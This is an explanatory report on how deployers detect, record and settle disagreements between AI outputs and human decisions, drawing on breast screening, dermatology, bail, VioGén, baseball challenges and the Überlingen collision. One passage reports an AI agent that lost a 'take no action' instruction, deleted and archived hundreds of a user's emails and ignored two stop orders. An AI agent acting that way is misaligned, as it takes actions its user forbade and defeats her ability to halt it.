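# Resolving Conflicts Between AI Outputs and Human Decisions in Deployment

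## What counts as a conflict between an AI output and a human decision

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank or make recommendations on cases that a person then decides. Sometimes the person decides against the system, and sometimes the patient, applicant or claimant disputes the result. Institutions have long had procedures for disagreements between people, such as second opinions, panels and appeals. When one of the judgements comes from software, someone has to decide what counts as a disagreement, how staff should record it, and who settles it.

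In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scan independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with software from Vara, a company that employs some of the authors. If a radiologist clears a scan that the software scores as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and prompts the radiologist to look again. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women, and the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment 1,077 times, and doctors later diagnosed breast cancer in 204 of those women. Radiologists kept their original assessment the other 1,156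 times. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet say how many of those 1,156 assessments were right, because women who are cleared normally have no biopsy and any missed cancer would come to light only over the next two or three years.

### The terms

The *output* is whatever the AI system produces for a case. In this example it is an alert, but it may also be a score, label, ranking, recommendation or proposed action. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the *decision-maker* is the person there with authority over the case. The *decision* is that person's choice, in this example whether to clear the scan or send it to the conference.

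A *disagreement* is a case in which the output and a person's own judgement point to different decisions, whoever is right. All 2,233 alerts were disagreements. The decision-maker can respond with an *override*, which means rejecting or changing the output. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to do this. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that decision-makers reject or change. It means little unless the denominator is stated, because the 1,156 rejected alerts come to 52% of the alerts but only 0.4% of the women screened with the software.

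A person who disagrees with an AI output has options besides accepting or overriding it. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) reports a survey of cardiologists on what they would do if an AI reading contradicted their own view of whether a patient had coronary disease. Most often they said they would order further tests, and many would ask a colleague. These are stated intentions, and cardiologists may act differently in a busy clinic.

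An *error* is an output or decision that was wrong for the case. Identifying an error requires a *reference outcome*, a later fact or expert finding that shows who was right, such as a biopsy result or a loan default. When an AI and a person disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong. But they can rank two equally good job candidates differently without either making a mistake, just as two people can. An error can also occur without a disagreement. If the radiologists and the software all miss the same tumour, no alert will appear.

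An appeal starts with the *affected person*, who is the patient, applicant, worker, claimant or user whom the decision concerns. She may ask for *human review*, in which a person within the deployer's organisation, or engaged by it, reconsiders the decision. She may also bring an *external appeal* before a body independent of the deployer, such as a tribunal or court. She can do either even when the decision-maker and the system agreed completely, and she will usually never learn of it when the two disagreed.

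Disagreement in this sense is common. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) describes a trial in which the software's findings differed from the radiology report on 28,261 chest X-rays, 30.3% of the total. Human readers also disagree with each other. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) reports that one of the two radiologists had scored the scan as negative in 23% of the cancers that a screening programme found. A deployer that treated every disagreement with its software as an incident would have too many to handle alongside its other work.

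### Three kinds of conflict

When a *decision-maker disagrees with an output*, she is usually the one who notices, provided she sees the output and has her own view to compare with it. Software can also make the comparison for her, as Vara's does. She can raise the disagreement herself, and so can a colleague or supervisor who sees both judgements. They have until the decision takes effect to resolve it. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that the software scored as highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on scans for which it gave no prediction. An air traffic controller who doubts a suggested flight path has less time, because the aircraft keeps moving while people discuss it.

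The German workflow also caught disagreements in the opposite direction. The software tags scans "normal" when it scores them as clearly unsuspicious, but radiologists sent 8,032 such scans to the consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. These disagreements needed no alert, because one reader's suspicion is enough to trigger the conference.

When an *affected person disputes an AI-influenced decision*, she knows about the decision but often not the output behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A rejected applicant has the most reason to raise the problem,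 but she has the least information about it and can't tell whether it affected her. An affected person may have weeks or months to complain, but the job, loan or benefit can be gone before anyone reviews the complaint.

The remaining kind of conflict arises when *a system acting on its own goes against a person's instruction*. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, set OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (software that carries out tasks in other programs by itself), to work on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. According to her later posts, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* draws on, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress the earlier part of the session, and her instruction was lost. The agent then trashed and archived hundreds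 of emails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, without effect. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. Readers later told her that the program has a built-in command for this, which is a plain "stop" message.

In the screening case, a person comes between the AI's output and the decision. When an agent has access to an inbox, its output is already an action. Only someone watching at that moment will notice the conflict, and they can do something about it only if they have a working way to stop the agent. They may have only seconds. In Yue's case, nobody doubted whose decision should have stood, but it was difficult to make that decision take effect.

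### Who turns out to be right

When a case has a reference outcome, it falls into one of four categories: both were right, only the system was right, only the person was right, or both were wrong. In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) split each category by what the person did after seeing the output, which makes eight. Their figures come from an experiment in which 109 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system that explained its reasons.

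| Before the advice | Cases | Dermatologist kept the diagnosis | Dermatologist changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 (right) | 58 (wrong) |
| Only the system right | 359 | 160 (wrong) | 199 (right) |
| Only the dermatologist right | 146 | 82 (right) | 64 (wrong) |
| Both wrong | 150 | 131 (wrong) | 19 (right) |

The two middle rows hold the disagreements, 505 of 1,508 cases. When the dermatologists kept their own answer, they were right 82 times and wrong 160 times, so in this experiment an override was about twice as likely to be wrong as right. When they switched to the system's answer, they were right 199 times and wrong 64 times. The 58 cases in the top row are odd because the dermatologist abandoned a correct answer that matched the system's. Wies and colleagues suspect that unrealistic explanations from the system were the cause. The two readings were at least two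 weeks apart, so some of these changes, and some of the others, may just be inconsistency.

Applying that ratio to other systems would be a mistake. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. A specialist reviewed the discrepancies and sided with the original report in all but two of them. The specialist could see both readings, so the review was not blind, but the contrast with the dermatologists is still large.

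The bottom row of the table counts 150 cases in which the person and the system were both wrong. Because the question had only two possible answers, they had agreed on the same wrong one, so a procedure that begins with a disagreement will never reach these cases. Where more answers are possible, the two can be wrong in different ways. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covers 18 breast cancers that came to light after a negative screening. The tool had given 8 of those scans a low risk score, and in another 7 it had marked the wrong part of the breast.

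An AI score can also be right for the wrong reason. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) lists 93 cancers that the AI flagged and human arbitrators dismissed. In 36 of them, the AI had not located the cancer correctly, so the arbitrators judged the marked spot correctly.

A bad outcome also does not prove that anyone erred. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of women whose cancers appeared between two screenings. In 82 of 119 cases, they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Whether a woman had cancer and whether a competent reader could have seen it are different questions, and a deployer has to choose between them before judging its staff or software.

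Some disputes have no reference outcome. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton made this point in an essay written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and there is no objectively correct answer to who deserves a job interview. The essay also borrows an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which an algorithm scores one candidate for a kidney at 9.542 and another at 9.541. A doctor who prefers the candidate with the lower score disagrees with the output, but it would be strange to say that either the doctor or the algorithm was mistaken. Evidence about accuracy can't settle which decision should stand in disputes like these. Someone entitled to do so has to choose what the decision is for, such as whether the bank wants more borrowers or fewer defaults.

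### Cases at the edge of the definitions

Suppose a radiologist corrects a measurement in a software-drafted report but leaves the recommendation unchanged. Both versions lead to the same treatment, so by the definition above there was no disagreement and no override. This distinction has a large effect on the numbers. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues found a discrepancy in 546 of their 650 scans (84%), but only 340 (52%) involved what they call an actionable nodule, one whose size, type or position could affect what doctors do next. Even that figure may be too high, since two of the nodules they print as actionable examples measure 4 and 2 millimetres, while their definition gives 6 millimetres as the usual threshold for a solid nodule. A workable test is whether the next person to read the document would act differently because of the edit. If not, the edit is still worth keeping as a sign that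 the software measures badly, but it should not count towards the override rate.

A harder case is a person who approves an output without forming a view. She has neither disagreed nor agreed in any useful sense, but her recorded approval looks the same as that of a colleague who spent ten minutes on the file. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem because no alarm went off.

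Vara's software illustrates why the timing of an AI output matters. Its alert appears only after the radiologist has made her own assessment, which limits automation bias, according to Eisemann and colleagues. The "normal" tag, however, is visible in the worklist beforehand, and they acknowledge that it may exploit the same bias, to the benefit of women who would otherwise be recalled needlessly. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with that tag, but this does not show that they had stopped looking, since such scans are probably easier to read. Agreement with a wrong output is also weak evidence that a person deferred to the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians' first diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when it was on screen and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden, a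 difference that chance could explain.

Rankings produce the hardest case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post, the system ranks them, and the hiring manager opens only the top 50 files. The employer rejects most of the other 950 without anyone considering them. The manager has no judgement about applicant 400 that could conflict with the ranking, so her override rate can be zero even if the system ranks good candidates too low every week. Gaube and colleagues describe this danger in their hiring example, where inadequate scores may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time. Such a case is best counted as a possible error without a disagreement. An error of this kind will come to light only if a rejected applicant complains or someone deliberately checks the unopened files.

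### Detecting, recording and resolving

Any procedure for handling these conflicts has to detect, record and resolve them. Detecting a conflict means noticing that an AI output and a person's judgement point to different decisions. Recording it means keeping both judgements, with enough context for someone else to understand them later. Resolving it means settling which decision stands. One way is an *authority rule*, which sets in advance whether the person's or the system's decision prevails. Another is *arbitration* by a third person or panel that gave neither of the first two judgements. A third is *escalation*, which passes the case to someone with more authority or expertise before anyone decides it. A deployer can be good at detection, recording or resolution and bad at the others. For example, a radiologist who dismisses an alert has resolved the disagreement in seconds, but unless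 the software stores what she saw and what she chose, nobody can later check whether she tends to be right.

The three tasks look different at each of the three layers of human oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. *Systemic oversight* covers many cases together, as when a designer watches for a decline in the system's performance and eventually retrains it. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties, and their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require retraining. At each layer people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A thousand rejected alerts from one type of scanner would matter a good deal to the designer, even though a single one may mean nothing to the radiologist's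 supervisor.

The layers describe roles, so one person may fill several. The radiologist who uses the software also oversees it in real time, and she has to report patterns of bad outputs to the people who can retrain it. Dividing the roles carries the risk that one overseer will leave a problem to another, which the group noticed when it filled in its template for the hiring example and found two designated overseers. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the group tried it on four use cases that it wrote up itself, so it provides a vocabulary and a checklist but no evidence yet that oversight on this plan catches more errors. It also gives the people affected by a system little to do. Gaube and colleagues place them in the task layer, not among the overseers, and in the hospital example the compliance officer decides what to do with patients' reports.

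## Whose decision should stand

The simplest rule gives the person the last word in every disagreement. An institution can also let the person depart from the output in only one direction, let a machine settle a limited number of challenges to human decisions, give the machine priority in a defined emergency, or send disagreements to a third person. The Debevoise & Plimpton essay describes two more options from the writer Lance Eliot: a compromise fixed in advance and a second machine.

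### The person prevails

The EU's AI Act comes close to this rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Under Article 14(4)(d), the company that supplies such a system must enable the people who oversee it to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 does not require anyone to use this power or to examine every output, although two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. The supplier must also provide the powers listed in Article 14(4) only "as appropriate and proportionate".

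Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A claims handler who needs her manager's permission to reject a score arguably lacks that authority, even if her screen has an override button.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary in the Polish legal publication In Principle, finds that no article explicitly requires deployers to keep a system under human oversight. Read literally, Article 26(2) only settles who does the overseeing if the deployer decides to have any. The commentary rejects that reading because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If the supplier forgets to include them, the commentary relies on the purposes stated in the Act's preamble. The argument is persuasive, but courts have had no occasion to test it.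 According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

Software can act first and still leave the final decision to a person. Debevoise & Plimpton give the example of a bank whose software blocks a credit card as soon as a purchase looks fraudulent, and a person can quickly reverse the block. They recommend this arrangement where even a short delay does harm, the action is easy to undo, and a person can quickly tell whether it was right. It would work badly for hiring, because the employer may have filled the job before anyone reviews the software's decision.

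### The person may depart in one direction only

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer another attack. It covers the whole country except the Basque Country and Catalonia, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. An officer fills in a form, the software calculates a score, and the score determines what protection the police offer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time if her score is among the lowest, and may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her house if it is among the highest.

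Officers can raise a VioGén score by hand if they believe the danger is greater, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). AlgorithmWatch does not say whether they can also lower it, so VioGén is only a probable example of a one-way rule.

The argument for such a rule is that an officer who wrongly lowers a score may leave a woman unprotected, which is worse than wasting police time by raising one needlessly. Debevoise & Plimpton defend a related rule for skin cancer, under which a suspicious mole is biopsied if either the doctor or the machine classifies it as cancerous.

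A one-way rule protects nobody if people don't use it. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept VioGén's automatic score in 95% of cases. That figure is old, and it doesn't show whether officers deferred too much, because the scores they kept may have been right. Outsiders have had little chance to check. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, August 2024) reported that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit.

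The rule also does not help when a score is too high. In VioGén, such a score can affect the accused man as well as the police budget, because officers send it to the prosecutors and judges handling the case.

### The machine settles a limited number of challenges

In 2026, Major League Baseball reversed the usual order by letting a machine overrule a human. The home plate umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call, and an automated tracking system then decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Challenges*. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one more, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026).

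Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the automated ball-strike system (ABS) overturned 5,686 calls (54%), according to Associated Press figures in KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. In the first three weeks, players challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The figures also leave out wrong calls that nobody challenged, and some players rarely use the option. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without challenging once.

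Success depended on who challenged and when. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. In the first three innings, when a failed challenge could still hurt a team later, players won 61%. In the ninth they had little reason to hold back, and they won only 40% of 1,366 challenges. The limit therefore seems to make players save their challenges for calls they are fairly sure about, as its designers presumably intended.

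It helps that the dispute is over a measurement, so nobody has to decide what a strike is for. The league defines the top of the strike zone as 53.5% of the player's height and the bottom as 27%, and the system measures where the ball passed. The process is also quick, at no more than about 15 seconds per challenge, according to Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026).

A bank or a benefits agency could copy the machine check but should be wary of copying the limit on challenges. A baseball team faces hundreds of pitches and can save a challenge for a better moment, but a claimant usually has only one case. It would make no sense for her to lose her right to object because two earlier claimants were wrong.

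### The machine prevails in an emergency

Debevoise & Plimpton would let the machine's decision stand when someone has to act fast, when a human mistake would do far more harm than a machine mistake, or when the person may be impaired. Their examples include security software that stops an employee from emailing a virus and a delivery truck that pulls over if its driver has fallen asleep. The worst known failure to settle such a rule in advance was in aviation and involved conventional automation, not AI.

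Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which follows fixed logic and does not learn from data. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

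On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev from Moscow with 69 people on board were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, he was working alone and had to move between two radar screens ten feet apart because a delayed flight needed help to land elsewhere. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his display and tried three times to call him, but couldn't get through.

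The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Times are in UTC.

- 21:34:42. TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- 21:34:49. The controller, who has noticed the conflict late, tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry.
- 21:34:56. The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. At the same moment, TCAS instructs his crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. About two seconds later the Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down.
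- 21:34:59. The Tupolev's copilot, who has no official role on this flight, points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor in command answers, "He is guiding us down."
- 21:35:03. The controller repeats his order and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. He then tells them that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left.
- 21:35:19. The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction. The controller is busy at the other screen.
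- 21:35:24. TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot objects again.
- 21:35:32. The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board die.

Each crew followed its manuals and training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, under which pilots follow the TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was ambiguous, since it described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control but elsewhere instructed pilots to obey it even when it contradicted a controller.

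Either rule might have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. According to the FAA, the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by impact, so the Boeing would also have passed above it if its crew had ignored the advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet. The planes collided because the crews followed different rules. A hospital has the same weakness if staff in one department trust an alarm and staff in the next trust the duty doctor, although they will usually have more than 36 seconds to notice the conflict.

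There were still good reasons to follow the machine. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, whereas the controller didn't know that the Boeing was descending. The investigators added that an advisory appears only after the other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and that stopping to check it with the controller could use up the time left to escape.

A near-collision in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions. Two Japan Air Lines jets came very close after a controller mixed up their flight numbers. One crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, against a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other descended as TCAS instructed. Nine people were seriously injured in the last-second manoeuvre. When the Überlingen accident happened 17 months later, international rules still left open whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller.

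Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that advisories take priority over controllers' instructions. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year. The present British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots may never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path, and is not responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart, until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Under ICAO's rules, a warning of a stall or of nearby ground takes priority over a collision advisory.

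Pilots still often depart from the rule. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew flew in the opposite direction or did not comply. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. Slow responses are part of the problem. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of responses were still wrong then. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency behind the study, admits it was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety.

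The agency's full report, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), adds that some aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only, so a rule in favour of the machine has no effect on those flights. Airbus has tried to improve compliance with the rule through a function that helps crews fly the advisory correctly.

### What a third person has to achieve

Under the remaining rule, a third person decides. Judging how well this works in breast screening requires evidence, but simple arithmetic shows what the arbiter has to achieve.

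Suppose a system and a person each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases. The system is right in 90% and the person in 85%. Their errors are independent, which means that a case that defeats one of them is no more likely than any other to defeat the other. On average, the cases divide as follows:

- both are right in 765 (0.90 × 0.85 × 1,000)
- only the system is right in 135 (0.90 × 0.15 × 1,000)
- only the person is right in 85 (0.10 × 0.85 × 1,000)
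- neither is right in 15 (0.10 × 0.15 × 1,000)

If the person always prevails, 850 decisions are correct, and if the system always prevails, 900 are. An arbiter sees only the 220 disagreements. If she is right in a share *p* of them, the total is 765 + 220*p*. To beat the system alone, she must be right in more than 135 disagreements, so *p* must be above about 61%. The system is right in exactly 135 of them, so she could match it by always siding with it. An arbiter who is right in 80% of disagreements brings the total to 941. Even a perfect arbiter can't exceed 985, because she doesn't see the 15 cases in which the person and the system are both wrong.

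Her accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to *p*, because disagreements are likely to include the hardest cases. Someone who is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often when they disagree with the AI.

A decision-maker who reconsiders after seeing the output is also settling a disagreement, between her own judgement and the system's. Dermatologists in the experiment by Wies and colleagues reached the right final diagnosis in 281 of their 505 disagreements with the system (56%). They would have been right in 359 (71%) if they had always accepted the system's answer.

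The person's errors and the system's are probably not independent. A blurred scan or a file that omits the decisive fact can mislead both, and a person who has already seen the output may copy its mistakes. The more their errors overlap, the less an arbiter can correct and the more accurate she must be to improve on the system. Suppose the two keep the same accuracy, but both are wrong in *b* cases instead of 15. Then only the system is right in 150 − *b* cases, only the person is right in 100 − *b*, and they disagree in 250 − 2*b*. With *b* at 60, the system is right in 90 of the 130 disagreements, so the arbiter has to be right in more than 69% of them to do better than the system alone. Even a perfect arbiter would get only 940 cases right. With *b* at 100, the person is also wrong whenever the system is, so no arbiter can improve on the system.

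The total also does not show what kinds of mistakes remain. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have a disease and 900 do not, and everyone is equally accurate in both groups. The figures below are averages, so some include fractions.

| Authority rule | Correct decisions | Missed cases, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prevails | 850 | 15 | 135 |
| System prevails | 900 | 10 | 90 |
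| Act if either says yes | 787 | 1.5 | 211.5 |
| Act only if both say yes | 963 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Arbiter right in 80% of disagreements | 941 | 5.9 | 53.1 |

Acting on a positive result from either the AI or the human is the least accurate rule in the table, but it misses the fewest sick people. Debevoise & Plimpton similarly argue that when checking moles, more mistakes overall can be worthwhile if the extra ones are only unnecessary biopsies. Acting only when both results are positive produces the most correct decisions but also misses the most sick people. A deployer that chose by accuracy alone would pick this rule, which would be a bad choice for a dangerous disease.

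### Whether human overrides improve decisions

The arithmetic does not show how often real people are right when they disagree with a system. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the economists used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others.

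They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events, though the authors call this evidence suggestive. An average override rate for the whole court would hide the difference between the two groups.

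*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more favourable result from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which created a natural experiment because the researchers could later calculate the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

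The two findings are compatible. The hotline staff were catching a malfunction that produced scores inconsistent with the facts in front of them, while the judges were mostly disagreeing with an algorithm that worked as intended. People may be good at noticing an absurd score and still be bad at improving on a reasonable one. The hotline study also defined a wrong score as one that differed from the tool's intended estimate, so it is better evidence that staff can detect faults than that they make the right decision for the child.

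*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and gains were more likely in tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, while adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

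The experiments predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, the unfavourable situation will become more common, although the meta-analysis can't show this. The meta-analysis also pools many experimental designs, and in most of them the participants were new to the system. Staff who use a tool every day could learn where it fails, or they could stop checking its output.

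More recent evidence weakens the case for simply letting machines take over. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. The difference from Angelova and colleagues' results may come from the tool, the court or how each team measured accuracy. The unblinded lung nodule comparison that Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues published in 2026 also favoured the human readers.

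The evidence supports no general rule about whether the AI or the human is right when they disagree. Deployers therefore have reason to measure how often each is right in their own disagreements, by type of case and, with enough cases, by decision-maker.

### The argument that people should prevail

Many people would still want a person to have the last word, and accuracy is only part of the reason. Their argument runs roughly like this:

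1. Context: a person can know relevant things about a case that the system does not.
2. Accountability: someone has to answer for the decision, and a person can do so while software cannot.
3. Legitimacy: people are entitled to have another person make the serious decisions about their lives.
4. Therefore, when a person and a system disagree, the person's decision should stand.

The premise about context holds in many cases. A doctor may know a patient's family history when the software has only a photograph of the mole. But knowing more does not guarantee deciding better, as the bail judges show. A judge who is free to use a relevant fact is also free to overreact to a shocking but uninformative one. The premise therefore supports an override most strongly when the decision-maker can point to a specific fact that the system lacked, and much less when she has the same facts and weighs them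 differently.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) challenges the premise that human oversight provides accountability. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and found two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, because a human safeguard appears to be in place. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the frontline worker rather than on the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

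A person or organization can also answer for a decision without making it. An airline can answer for a rule that its pilots follow TCAS, and a hospital can answer for its choice of software. The premise supports having an identifiable person or body responsible for each system, with the power to stop it, but it doesn't imply that the most junior person in the process should win every disagreement.

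Legitimacy depends least on accuracy. *In Principle* argues that the AI Act's drafters deliberately gave people primacy out of respect for human autonomy, despite doubts about whether anyone can oversee a machine with greater abilities. Some of the same feeling appears among people in baseball. *Defector* reports the league's claim that its minor-league tests showed a clear preference for the challenge system over having the machine call every pitch, though the league is describing its own product.

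One objection is that a person who approves outputs without reading the files adds little legitimacy. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by a careless official also has a grievance, and it's not clear that she should prefer this to a correct decision by a machine. Debevoise & Plimpton warn that always letting the human decision stand will increase errors and legal risk for some decisions. Where a reference outcome exists, these added errors and risks have to be weighed against the value of a human decision.

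Where no such outcome exists, as with the two nearly equal kidney candidates, the objection is much weaker. The question is then whether the doctor, her hospital or the public has the right to decide what is fair. Legitimacy is a strong reason to keep that choice with people, though it may be better for them to make it once, in a published rule, than case by case.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone, but his proposal puts the burden of proof on the deployer. In the 1,000-case example, a deployer that defended human overrides on grounds of accuracy would have to show that its staff, having seen the output, settle more than 61% of disagreements correctly.

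## How disagreements are detected

A deployer can't measure how well its staff settle disagreements with an AI until it can find them, and many are never recorded. Suppose a loan officer is about to refuse an application, sees a favourable AI score and approves the loan instead. If the software stores only the score and the final decision, the two match and the disagreement is lost. The records will show only the disagreements in which she kept her own view.

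In the experiment by Wies and colleagues, dermatologists deferred to the system in more than half of their disagreements with it. Those cases would have looked like agreement if the researchers had not recorded each dermatologist's first diagnosis.

Researchers also need a person's first judgement, made before seeing the AI output, to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a proposal to count the cases in which people were right at first but changed their minds because of a wrong output. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether the output caused a mistake or the person would have made it unaided.

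### Five ways to compare the two judgements

The design that reveals the most disagreements has the person decide before seeing the AI's output. She enters a provisional decision, the software stores it and displays the output, and she then keeps or changes her answer. This makes every disagreement visible, including those in which she changes her answer to match the AI's. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also found that deciding first makes people less likely to over-rely on an AI recommendation.

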